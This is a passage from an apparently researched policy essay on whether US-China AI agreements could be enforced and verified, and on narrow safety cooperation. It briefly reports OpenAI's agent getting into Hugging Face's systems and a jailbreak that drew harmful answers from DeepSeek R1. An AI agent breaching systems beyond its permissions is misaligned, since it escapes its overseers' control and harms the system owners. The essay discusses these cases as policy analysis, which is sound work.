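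American policy may also have contributed to the relapse. By 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs on China over a long list of grievances, and China would almost certainly have faced most of those tariffs even if its hackers had fully complied with the agreement. The threat of tariffs therefore probably gave Beijing little reason to comply.

### Germ weapons and COVID-19

Chang's example, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile purposes, and requires them to destroy any they already have. Chang is right that it has no real means of enforcement. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States all have vetoes, but no inspectors visit laboratories. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001,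 partly to protect the secrets of its own biodefense programs and drug companies. That leaves only an annual exchange of information. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), just over 110 of the 186 members submitted anything in 2024.

This arrangement did little to restrain the Soviet Union, and Chang could have made his argument with that case alone. The Soviet Union joined in 1975 and secretly kept a large offensive program going. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The State Department first accused Moscow of violating the treaty in 1984, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the program existed in 1992. The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program and still runs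 it.

The American findings about China are more limited. The State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that it reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague, ricin and other agents. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if the dates are right, it was in breach for several years. It has submitted a declaration every year since 1989 but has never mentioned the program. The department has no evidence that China destroyed what it had, and is also concerned about Chinese military research on marine toxins.

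For more recent years, however, the department lists China's current work as a "compliance concern" rather than a "violation" of the treaty, meaning that the facts or legal questions remain too uncertain for a finding. It does accuse Russia and North Korea of violations. Chang goes further than the department, writing in the Gatestone Institute essay that China maintains "a string of biological weapons facilities, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology." The State Department names two historical production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, but not the Wuhan institute.

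Even the official findings call for some caution, because much of the evidence is secret and the State Department, which finds the United States in compliance with everything, is hardly a neutral judge. Officials also sometimes go beyond what their own reports support. The Federation of American Scientists criticized Marshall Billingslea, an arms control envoy in Trump's first term, for claiming that Russia had exploited weak verification in a nuclear treaty, because the compliance report gave no basis for the claim. But Beijing has done little to address the concerns about its own compliance. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chinese officials had refused for the second year in a row to meet American counterparts about the biological concerns.

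Chang makes a much more serious accusation, that China deliberately spread COVID-19 beyond its borders. US intelligence agencies have reached no such conclusion. In an unclassified summary from August 2021, they judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon and that Chinese officials did not know about it before the first outbreak. They have disagreed about where it came from. The FBI favored a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and the Energy Department later did so with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA also judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. Other agencies had leaned toward natural transmission from an animal.

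De la Bruyère and Picarsic's "likely" therefore has some official support, though most of the agencies are less confident, and Chang's "deliberately" has none. The 2021 judgments do not settle what officials did once they knew about the outbreak, so someone could still suspect that they let travelers carry the virus abroad on purpose, but secrecy, delay and fear of economic damage explain the same conduct without that intent. An accident at a civilian laboratory would not by itself have violated the Biological Weapons Convention, because the treaty allows research for peaceful and protective purposes.

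### Promises with a better record

China stopped nuclear testing in July 1996 and signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so the moratorium is mostly a voluntary commitment. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary by praising the country's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility." For a long time, the moratorium looked like Beijing's best arms control credential.

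The United States now disputes China's record on nuclear testing. The Washington Times (2020) reported an American accusation that China was blocking data from sensors in the international network that detects underground explosions. On February 6, 2026, the State Department went further and accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. The last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia had expired that same week, and the Trump administration was arguing that any new one must include China. That timing gives outsiders a reason to want the evidence, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

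Both sides could be partly right. Seismometers around the world can detect a full-size underground explosion, but they may miss a very small one in a well-chosen cavity. China may have stopped large tests while continuing a few that are too small to detect easily. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments had been quietly discussing China's arsenal amid these doubts. The following month, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pushing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. If Beijing agrees, it will be accepting the kind of intrusion that Chang assumes it never would, although a test site is easier to inspect than software.

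China has a better record under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, despite one breach. It agreed to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had been rising since about 2012, when they should have been falling. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 percent of the increase to eastern China. The source was probably factories breaking Chinese law. Chinese authorities shut down illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The treaty worked because foreign scientists could detect the breach from outside the country, and because Beijing had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers. A fund financed by richer countries had also been paying for much of the switch away from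 CFC-11.

Beijing also kept a smaller promise, listed in the same White House fact sheet as the hacking agreement. Obama and Xi committed to ban nearly all ivory imports and exports and to halt the domestic trade. China closed its legal ivory market at the end of 2017, though smuggling continued. The same two leaders made both promises on the same visit, so China's general trustworthiness can't explain why the ivory promise fared better than the hacking one.

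### Arms control as a "struggle"

McGuire, who handled arms control with Russia at the State Department before working on AI, calls China's record of abiding by such commitments "poor." For example, Washington sanctioned three Chinese entities in 2021 for supplying Iran, North Korea and Syria with goods that could help them build nuclear-capable missiles, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022). In such cases, it is often unclear whether Beijing approved the sales or failed to stop them.

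McGuire puts more weight on how Chinese strategists think. He says leading military writers have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China has also never been through an equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing substantive in nuclear negotiations before that crisis, but agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of it. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders lack the fear that made those agreements possible.

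If McGuire is right, the main difficulty is getting Beijing to sign. A government that sees every limit as a trap should be slow to accept one, while a government that plans to cheat has good reason to sign quickly and benefit from the other side's restraint. De la Bruyère and Picarsic expect China to sign and cheat. McGuire expects it to avoid meaningful limits and also to break any it accepts. Both could be true, but the reluctance he describes is weak evidence that China would cheat. Beijing may even be reluctant because it takes written limits seriously. American strategists have often worried that arms control would make them give up an advantage, yet the United States has kept some of the agreements it signed.

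### When cheating pays

The comparison from the nuclear pledge also helps here, with the risk of getting caught in place of the risk of an accident. *G* is still the gain from cheating. If others would detect the breach with probability *d*, and detection would bring a penalty *P*, a government has a reason to cheat if

*G* > *d* × *P*.

If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. *P* should include only what the government could have avoided by complying, so tariffs that were coming anyway don't count.

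There was little to gain from cheating on ivory. The same was true of CFC-11, at least for the government, and monitoring stations made cheating easy to detect once scientists looked for the source. In 2015 the hackers' gains were large, but American investigators were good at identifying them and sanctions looked imminent. By 2018 investigators could still catch them, but the part of the penalty that depended on their behavior had shrunk. Violations of the Biological Weapons Convention are hard to detect and carry almost no penalty, and the Soviet Union took full advantage of this.

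Being able to see a violation does not help much by itself. Public trade statistics showed that China had missed its Phase One purchase targets, yet in December 2025, nearly four years after the deadline, ITIF was still urging Washington to respond with tariffs. Other countries could also see petroleum reaching North Korea, but China could veto any Security Council action against it for allowing this. These incentives fit the record better than the idea that China always cheats, but a handful of cases can't prove that incentives explain everything, especially when nobody outside Beijing knows how its leaders estimated the gains.

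If Beijing stayed silent on an AI incident channel, the most likely reason would be embarrassment, as it may have been in the first weeks of COVID-19. Beijing could gain much more by breaking a limit on frontier models (a large *G*), which makes Chang's objection strong in that case. Washington could raise the penalty for breaking such a limit by threatening to cut off more chips, but the threat would do little to deter Beijing if American inspectors could not tell what a Chinese data center was training.

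## Whether an AI agreement could be checked

McGuire writes that an agreement restraining China's AI development "would be impossible to verify," and Chang says much the same. Dodge and Hochberg, who give the fullest explanation, argue that someone could use the same model for legal work, a phishing campaign and protein research in a single day, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. They say countries compete over chip time, engineers, electricity and model weights (a model's trained parameters), and that "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings."

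They are right about the phishing campaign. But chips are physical objects, and Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to keep them out of China, which requires some idea of where they go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out ways to enforce that policy and adds that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. If nobody could track chips, the hawks' preferred policy would be hard to enforce too. A hawk can answer that export controls still slow China down when some chips get through, whereas a treaty that can be evaded slows down only the side that obeys it. That is a fair answer, and it makes the amount of evasion important.

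### What outsiders can see

An agreement might cap how many AI chips a country holds or the size of its training runs, in which developers feed data through a model to set its weights. It might instead restrict certain military uses or the release of dangerous models.

Chips are the easiest of these to check, because a few companies make them and they sit in large buildings. From outside, a forbidden training run looks like any other heavy use of a data center, so an observer can tell only that the site has enough chips and power for one. The release of an open-weight model is public, and American experts could download and test it the same day. By then it would be too late to stop the model from spreading, because people can copy the weights without being detected. Governments would therefore want tests before release and some assurance that the developer had not swapped in a different model.

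Military uses are the hardest to check. An air force could change its drones' targeting software overnight without changing their hardware. McGuire calls nuclear launch "a class of one," meaning it is the only military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. If McGuire is right, the two governments may never discuss how to inspect other military uses.

### The size of a forbidden training run

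Suppose the two governments banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic. California's SB 53 already regulates developers above that level. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice. The run would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

where a chip-second is one chip working for one second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a developer who wanted to finish in that time would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the servers and networking around them, they would draw about 45 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put 100,000 H100s at roughly 150 megawatts, which gives nearly the same answer.

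A single site of that size would be hard to miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that analysts with satellite images can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square meters, so a row of tall cooling towers beside it looks odd. A data center a tenth of that size has cooling equipment similar to that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin, since it comes from one analysis in which a computer program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

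Electricity records are another clue, because a data center draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Inspectors would also need the local utility to share its records, whereas satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission.

A cheater can get under the 10-megawatt line in several ways, as the same calculation shows.

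| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at one site | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| The same run over one year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| The same run over two years | 4,000 | 5.5 MW |
| The same run in 90 days across five sites | 6,400 per site | 9 MW per site |
| A third of the operations, 90 days, one site | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| A ninth of the operations, 90 days, one site | 3,600 | 5 MW |

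The five-site row leaves out the efficiency lost by splitting the run. Chips in one building exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Developers have reduced the need for constant exchange by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then averaging the results. The team that trained INTELLECT-1 this way synchronized its sites only every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), and could have lengthened the interval further to disguise the traffic pattern.

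*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what a cheater would need to evade a treaty by splitting training across many small sites. The strictest treaty proposal in the literature would make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. To reach 10²⁶ operations without registering anything, a cheater would need 4,706 separate sites, each with 16 chips and an ordinary household internet connection. The roughly 75,000 chips would require $3.8 billion of hardware, and the run would take up to two years. Because each site has so little memory, the model would have to be smaller than is efficient for that much computation, and would be about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the operations. These figures extrapolate a long way from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the real cost could be quite different.

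A government could afford $3.8 billion, but it would have more trouble acquiring 75,000 chips unnoticed and keeping thousands of sites secret. It would need to do this only if the other side was enforcing the 16-chip rule. If the other side relied on satellites alone, five medium-sized buildings might be enough to avoid detection.

The table's last two rows are more worrying for supporters of a treaty. Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match a run forbidden today with about 3,600 chips after two years. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would also have allowed GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, according to an estimate Rahman cites. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which by the same calculation takes only about 1,100 chips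 for 90 days.

Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction makes cheating cheaper. Rahman finds that at 10²⁴ operations, the limit in that strictest proposal, a patient cheater would need only two unregistered sites and $1.6 million of hardware. Satellites would not find those sites.

### Counting chips

Because of these problems, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers. Splitting a training run across many sites doesn't help a cheater who cannot get the chips, and it usually requires more of them.

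A chip registry would start at the factory, where inspectors would record each chip's serial number. They would then follow the chip through packaging and shipping to a declared data center, whose owner would have to report any later transfer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the special memory these chips need, so there are few places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could technically work now for new chips, but they leave out the considerable legal and political obstacles. For example, some AI chips come from Chinese factories, and Beijing would have to let inspectors count them.

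The chips already in circulation are harder to count. The research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for, roughly thirty times as many as the forbidden run needs. Those chips presumably belong to many owners and are not all in one place, but a registry started tomorrow would still be missing many chips.

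Once a chip is on the register, inspectors need to confirm that it stays where its owner says. Avellar and Grunewald describe two new methods that Washington could introduce within about a year. In the first, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip answers with a code that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Nvidia is developing a version of this, and in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. In the second method, officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owners a day or two to send those chips in, for instance to the nearest American embassy.

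A smuggler could try to beat the first method by faking the delay or taking over one of the servers, or beat the second by putting a genuine serial number on the wrong chip. Both methods would still make smuggling riskier and more expensive, but neither would show what a chip is computing.

### Going inside the data center

Inspectors could start visiting data centers now if governments allowed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable," though it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The owner hands over an inventory, and inspectors compare it with the serial numbers on a random sample of machines. They can also install tamper-resistant cameras to check that nobody removes the chips afterward.

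Even this simple procedure can go wrong. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. By Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the smugglers had already shipped the real servers, so they showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Inspectors could guard against this by checking that the machines run, but a government could presumably stage a more convincing deception than private smugglers.

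An honest inventory still doesn't reveal what the machines are training. The most influential answer comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model. The proposed system would work roughly like this:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves the piece of the model the chip is working on, and stores a short digital fingerprint of it.
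2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, examine them for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce a record of a training run that would have led to it. Inspectors test the record by repeating parts of the run.

A developer who trained a forbidden model would have to hide the chips or invent a false history that produced the same fingerprints, which is probably very difficult.

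Inspectors could catch a large run by examining only a few chips. Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips carries out a run slightly above 10²⁶ operations. Finishing within a month would take nearly half the chips, so each randomly chosen chip would have almost an even chance of holding evidence. Shavit calculates that inspecting about 60 chips a year, or five a month, would give a 90 percent chance of catching the run. Spreading the run over a longer period would barely help the owner avoid detection, because inspectors would have more months to find one of the chips used.

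Shavit estimated that doing the job for runs ten times smaller, anywhere in the world, would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips worldwide and would roughly double with 20 million.

Nobody has built this system. Shavit presents it as a design with unsolved problems, including that many older chips lack the security features it needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers it alongside devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and sensors that would measure their power use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think each approach could eventually provide good evidence of compliance, but that a determined state could probably get around all of them until researchers make substantial progress.

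Scher and Thiergart likewise judged that most of the methods they examined would need years of research. One exception was limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside, which could carry answers to users' questions but not the updates that a large training run must share. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors to check that nobody added a cable.

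Inspectors also have a crude method that works today. If they cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner can switch the chips off, and the inspectors can check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes a monitored site controllable even if cleverer methods fail. It would be enormously expensive, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting it without a serious scare first. But with enough access, inspectors could be confident about any data center they knew of, so "impossible to verify" is partly a claim about politics. Chang's doubt that governments would ever grant such access is therefore a better objection than the complexity of the code.

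### People who might talk

A secret training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary spying, which doesn't require an agreement, as the methods closest to ready, since governments have used all of them before.

How well whistleblowing would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreign inspectors would take a terrible risk, whatever protections the treaty promised. An American engineer might feel freer to talk, which supports the hawks' complaint that agreements bind open societies more tightly. But large projects run for a long time, and people change jobs, fall out with their bosses and emigrate. Thousands of small sites would be far more vulnerable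 to whistleblowers than one underground hall with a carefully chosen staff.

### Hidden sites

The most useful numbers for a hawk in the technical literature are probably those on how many chips China could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is actively hiding it, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 32,000-chip run falls within the range and would need only about 3 percent of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China without identifying the company that owns them.

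The most exotic hiding place is the seabed. Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable there, but maintenance would not. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and fixing such faults often means unplugging something and plugging it back in. A rich government could install many spares instead, but ships laying power cables would attract attention. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

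Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. It later began to consider everything it could learn about a country's nuclear activities. An AI inspectorate could do the same by comparing chip sales, construction permits, electricity use and informants' reports. A site that escapes one check may not escape them all, though a government that controls the permits and the power company has a large advantage in hiding one.

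### Inspection as espionage

An inspector with enough access to confirm what a developer is training may also learn how to train it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the ideal verification scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

The United States has more to lose from inspections if its developers are ahead. Training methods that a Chinese inspector took home from an American laboratory would help China more than a few smuggled chips. The theft of designs from Westinghouse is a good reason to take this risk seriously. Beijing also has reason to worry, because some American strategists have proposed deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them, and a full list of Chinese data centers would identify potential targets.

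Engineers have partial answers. In Shavit's design, a fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, and owners could remove a server's storage before sending the server to a neutral site for examination. Checking a training record is harder, because someone has to rerun parts of the training on a computer that both governments trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order." China would suspect hidden access in any American-designed chip, and Americans would be unlikely to accept a Chinese replacement.

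How much each side would reveal depends on what it has agreed to. Counting chips exposes the size and rough location of a country's AI program, and foreign intelligence agencies probably know much of that already. Checking a training run could expose the methods used to train the model. Governments that would never let anyone examine their training records might therefore accept an agreement limited to chip numbers.

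### Rules about software

Inspection works least well for rules on what people do with a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that methods designed for one large cluster run into problems when users spread a model across many untrusted machines. The authorities then have to rely on controlling the chips instead, which helps little if a stolen or copied model can run on hardware that is already widespread.

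Testing a model before release is more promising. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a protected part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, and then confirming that the developer releases the same model. But existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a government's hackers, and the tests are still immature. Baker and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Even if inspectors prove that a model stayed under a training limit or passed a test, it might still be dangerous because the negotiators chose the wrong limit or test.

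### Where the hawks' claim holds

The hawks are right, for now, that the most ambitious agreements could not be reliably checked. If Washington and Beijing agreed tomorrow to stop training more capable models, and Beijing hid a training site and protected it from informants, the United States could not be confident of finding it. The hawks are also right that limits on most military uses could not be reliably checked, and it is hard to see what research would change that.

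"Impossible" is too strong a word for checking a limit on very large data centers or new chips. Some cheating might go unnoticed, but a government deciding whether to cheat weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Inspectors therefore only need to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. McGuire seems to accept this, since he expects that if the American lead grew much larger, Beijing would comply with an agreement for fear that superior American models could detect its cheating.

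The claim matters little for the more modest steps. Experts at a Track 2 meeting make no commitments that need verifying. If Beijing ignores a call on the incident channel, Washington will know, though it may never learn about an accident that Beijing chose not to report. When evaluators share testing methods, the danger is that they will reveal too much, and inspections would not prevent that. Inspectors could not verify the nuclear pledge, but each government has its own reasons to keep it.

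Governments can also work on verification before they reach an agreement. Avellar and Grunewald point out that Washington could test location checks and inspections on its own chip exports, where they would be useful immediately. A hawk who wants tighter export controls has good reason to support that work, even if it also makes a future agreement with Beijing easier to check.

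## The proposal for narrow technical cooperation

American and Chinese experts could work together on verification and other subjects before their governments agree to any limits. On the eve of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Singer argued for starting with tests for extreme risks. Christina Knight and Singer had made a longer case a month earlier in *Foreign Affairs*, in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). They propose that each country tell the other how it looks for dangers in its models, but not what it finds.

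*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) presents a Chinese version of the proposal, covering misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider social harms, including harms to children and jobs. In the University of Technology Sydney essay, Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du add an argument about shared infrastructure.

### Why help a rival make its AI safer?

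A dangerous model built in China can hurt Americans too. Knight and Singer cite US government tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model from 2025. When testers used a standard jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety controls, the model gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American systems. Chinese models have spread widely since then. By September 2026 they carried most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, according to Yang, though that leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Google.

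A US ban on Chinese models would not stop a terrorist in another country from downloading one. Zhang and Du point out that a cyber incident could also spread through third countries and widely used software, so both governments have an interest in containing it early.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls the general approach "AI safety in parallel." Each government would reduce the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. Meetings would help each side do this better, and binding agreements would be a bonus. Chang's main objection, that nobody could enforce an agreement, therefore doesn't apply. A hawk would instead have to show that the meetings would do harm or achieve too little to be worthwhile.

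### Tests for biological and cyber misuse

Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries compare how they set up red teams, how they use AI models in place of human testers, and how they test agents that browse the web or write code. Some tests need a laboratory, such as a "wet-lab proxy study," in which researchers with different amounts of training try to make a substance in a controlled facility with an AI model's help. If they work faster or more accurately than they could with published literature alone, the model has added to the danger. American and Chinese experts could discuss security rules for the laboratory and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones, without sharing their prompts or specialized biology.

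Knight and Singer would also have the two countries discuss safeguards that sit outside a model, such as content filters, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. In both countries, these external safeguards fail against sophisticated attackers and block legitimate biodefense researchers.

Washington would gain if Chinese developers found dangerous capabilities in time to act on them, especially before releasing a model that nobody can withdraw. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice of testing for such capabilities but have not systematically adopted it. They could learn to run these tests routinely. Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from China's experience of running mandatory registration and testing, without copying its controls on speech.

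### Incident warnings

Xiao warned in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that a malfunctioning AI agent may look like a deliberate attack to the country it hits. In a later essay, Xiao suggests that agencies in both countries name contact points for AI emergencies. The two governments have since agreed on an incident channel but still need to work out how to make it useful.

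Washington would gain time and an explanation, and possibly help. Xiao notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain OpenAI's agent when it got into Hugging Face's systems.

Beijing could learn from a warning where American systems are weak, and the risk is greatest if the warning describes a flaw that attackers can still exploit. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report software flaws to the government within two days, and American researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence uses the reports. American officials could reduce this risk by naming the systems in danger but withholding how the attack works until engineers have fixed the flaw.

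Either side may also stay silent because, as Zhang and Du observe, whoever reports a failure bears the cost of making everyone else safer.

Political crises could shut the channel down. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that a defense telephone line also became practically unusable, though it still formally existed. The paper recommends confining the AI channel to technical information and using it routinely. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, would add regular meetings modelled on the US-China talks about military encounters at sea. Those talks are a mixed precedent, because Beijing cancelled them too after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in 2024. Routine use would probably help the channel survive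 ordinary quarrels, but relying on it in a crisis over Taiwan wouldn't be safe.

### Definitions of dangerous behavior

The two governments also need some agreement about what deserves a warning. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests a common definition of an "AI incident" so that each country's monitoring system can use the other's reports. Xiao proposes voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, along with protected categories of infrastructure. Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety have already drafted some red lines, which rule out AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators.

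Washington would better understand what a Chinese warning or test result means, and would reveal very little that is secret to Beijing, since both sides would mostly be writing down what they already know.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) and found some basis for shared definitions. They judged the overlap to be at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since rescinded one of the most important, Biden's executive order on AI. The two sides can also use similar wording with different intentions.

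The hawks' worry that talks legitimize Beijing is strongest here. Knight and Singer acknowledge that Chinese regulators have historically focused on "content security," which largely means stopping AI from giving politically undesirable answers. If the two governments issued a broad joint definition of safe AI, Beijing could present its censorship as part of an agreed standard. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) goes beyond the narrow proposals and suggests that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not intend to destabilize the Communist Party's authority, which is close to the legitimation hawks fear.

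But a definition of a biological or cyber danger doesn't have to mention political speech. A meeting about pathogens gives the party little status beyond what it already gets from a presidential summit.

### Protection against theft

A careful developer can still lose control of a model if someone steals its weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards for protecting weights, including specifications for secure hardware and ways for an outsider to confirm that protections exist without seeing the weights. Countries have already worked on common standards in cryptography while keeping their own secure systems.

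Washington would gain because a criminal group that could not break into an American company might break into a Chinese one. However, Chinese companies could use the same protections against American intelligence agencies, which might prefer those companies to stay vulnerable. The benefit is also limited while many leading Chinese models are open-weight, because criminals can download those models without breaking in. This looks like the weakest proposal unless Chinese developers start keeping their best models closed.

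### Safety knowledge and capability knowledge

An essay from CISS, the Tsinghua center where Xiao works, calls on the two countries to "decouple" governing risks from competing over capabilities. All the narrow proposals depend on separating the two at least roughly. The usual precedent is the permissive action link. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same reasoning to alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its developers intend, and argues that rivals have an incentive to spread solutions.

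The analogy is imperfect because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, while an AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to that owner, which could be an army. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both safer and better at their work. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train it to produce more of the kind people prefer. Brundage and Werner, who favor cooperation, admit that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined."

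Sheehan would weigh the two effects against each other. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. But a percentage of safety and a percentage of capability are not in the same units, so it may help to spell out the comparison. Suppose that Chinese developers would use a technique for safety with probability *a*, that it would then cut the chance of a disaster reaching the United States by *r*, and that the disaster would cost *L*. If the technique also strengthened Chinese models, at a cost to the United States of *C*, Washington should share it if

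*a* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance Chinese developers would use the technique, and that their using it would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Sharing it would then be worth $500 million before subtracting *C*. For advice on organizing a red team, *C* is probably close to zero. For a better training method, it might be far more than $500 million.

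The hawks' best point is about *a*. Chinese developers would almost certainly use anything that made their models more capable, but they might ignore whatever made the models safer. This matters a great deal when a developer can adopt one kind of improvement without the other, and less when the two come together, as they do with human feedback.

Evaluators use special techniques to bring out a model's full abilities, because they want to know how much harm it could do. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step," which significantly improved models' performance on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their systems. A rival who learned a new technique of this kind at a safety meeting could immediately use it for any purpose. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability could also use a precise test for that ability to measure progress.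 So the hawks are right that some shared tests would help China improve its models, and Singer's limits on what to share are necessary.

### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues, a group that includes Singer, examined four areas of research. For each, they asked whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, give the rival a relative advantage, expose other sensitive information, or provide an opening for sabotage or misuse. Their reasoning comes to roughly this:

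| Area | What rivals would work on | Main dangers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about models and data centers | Exposing hardware or security systems; hidden back doors | Lower |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, incident definitions, security standards | Governments bending standards to suit themselves | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Shared software and computing power for safety research | Use of the same tools to build stronger AI; tampering | Higher |
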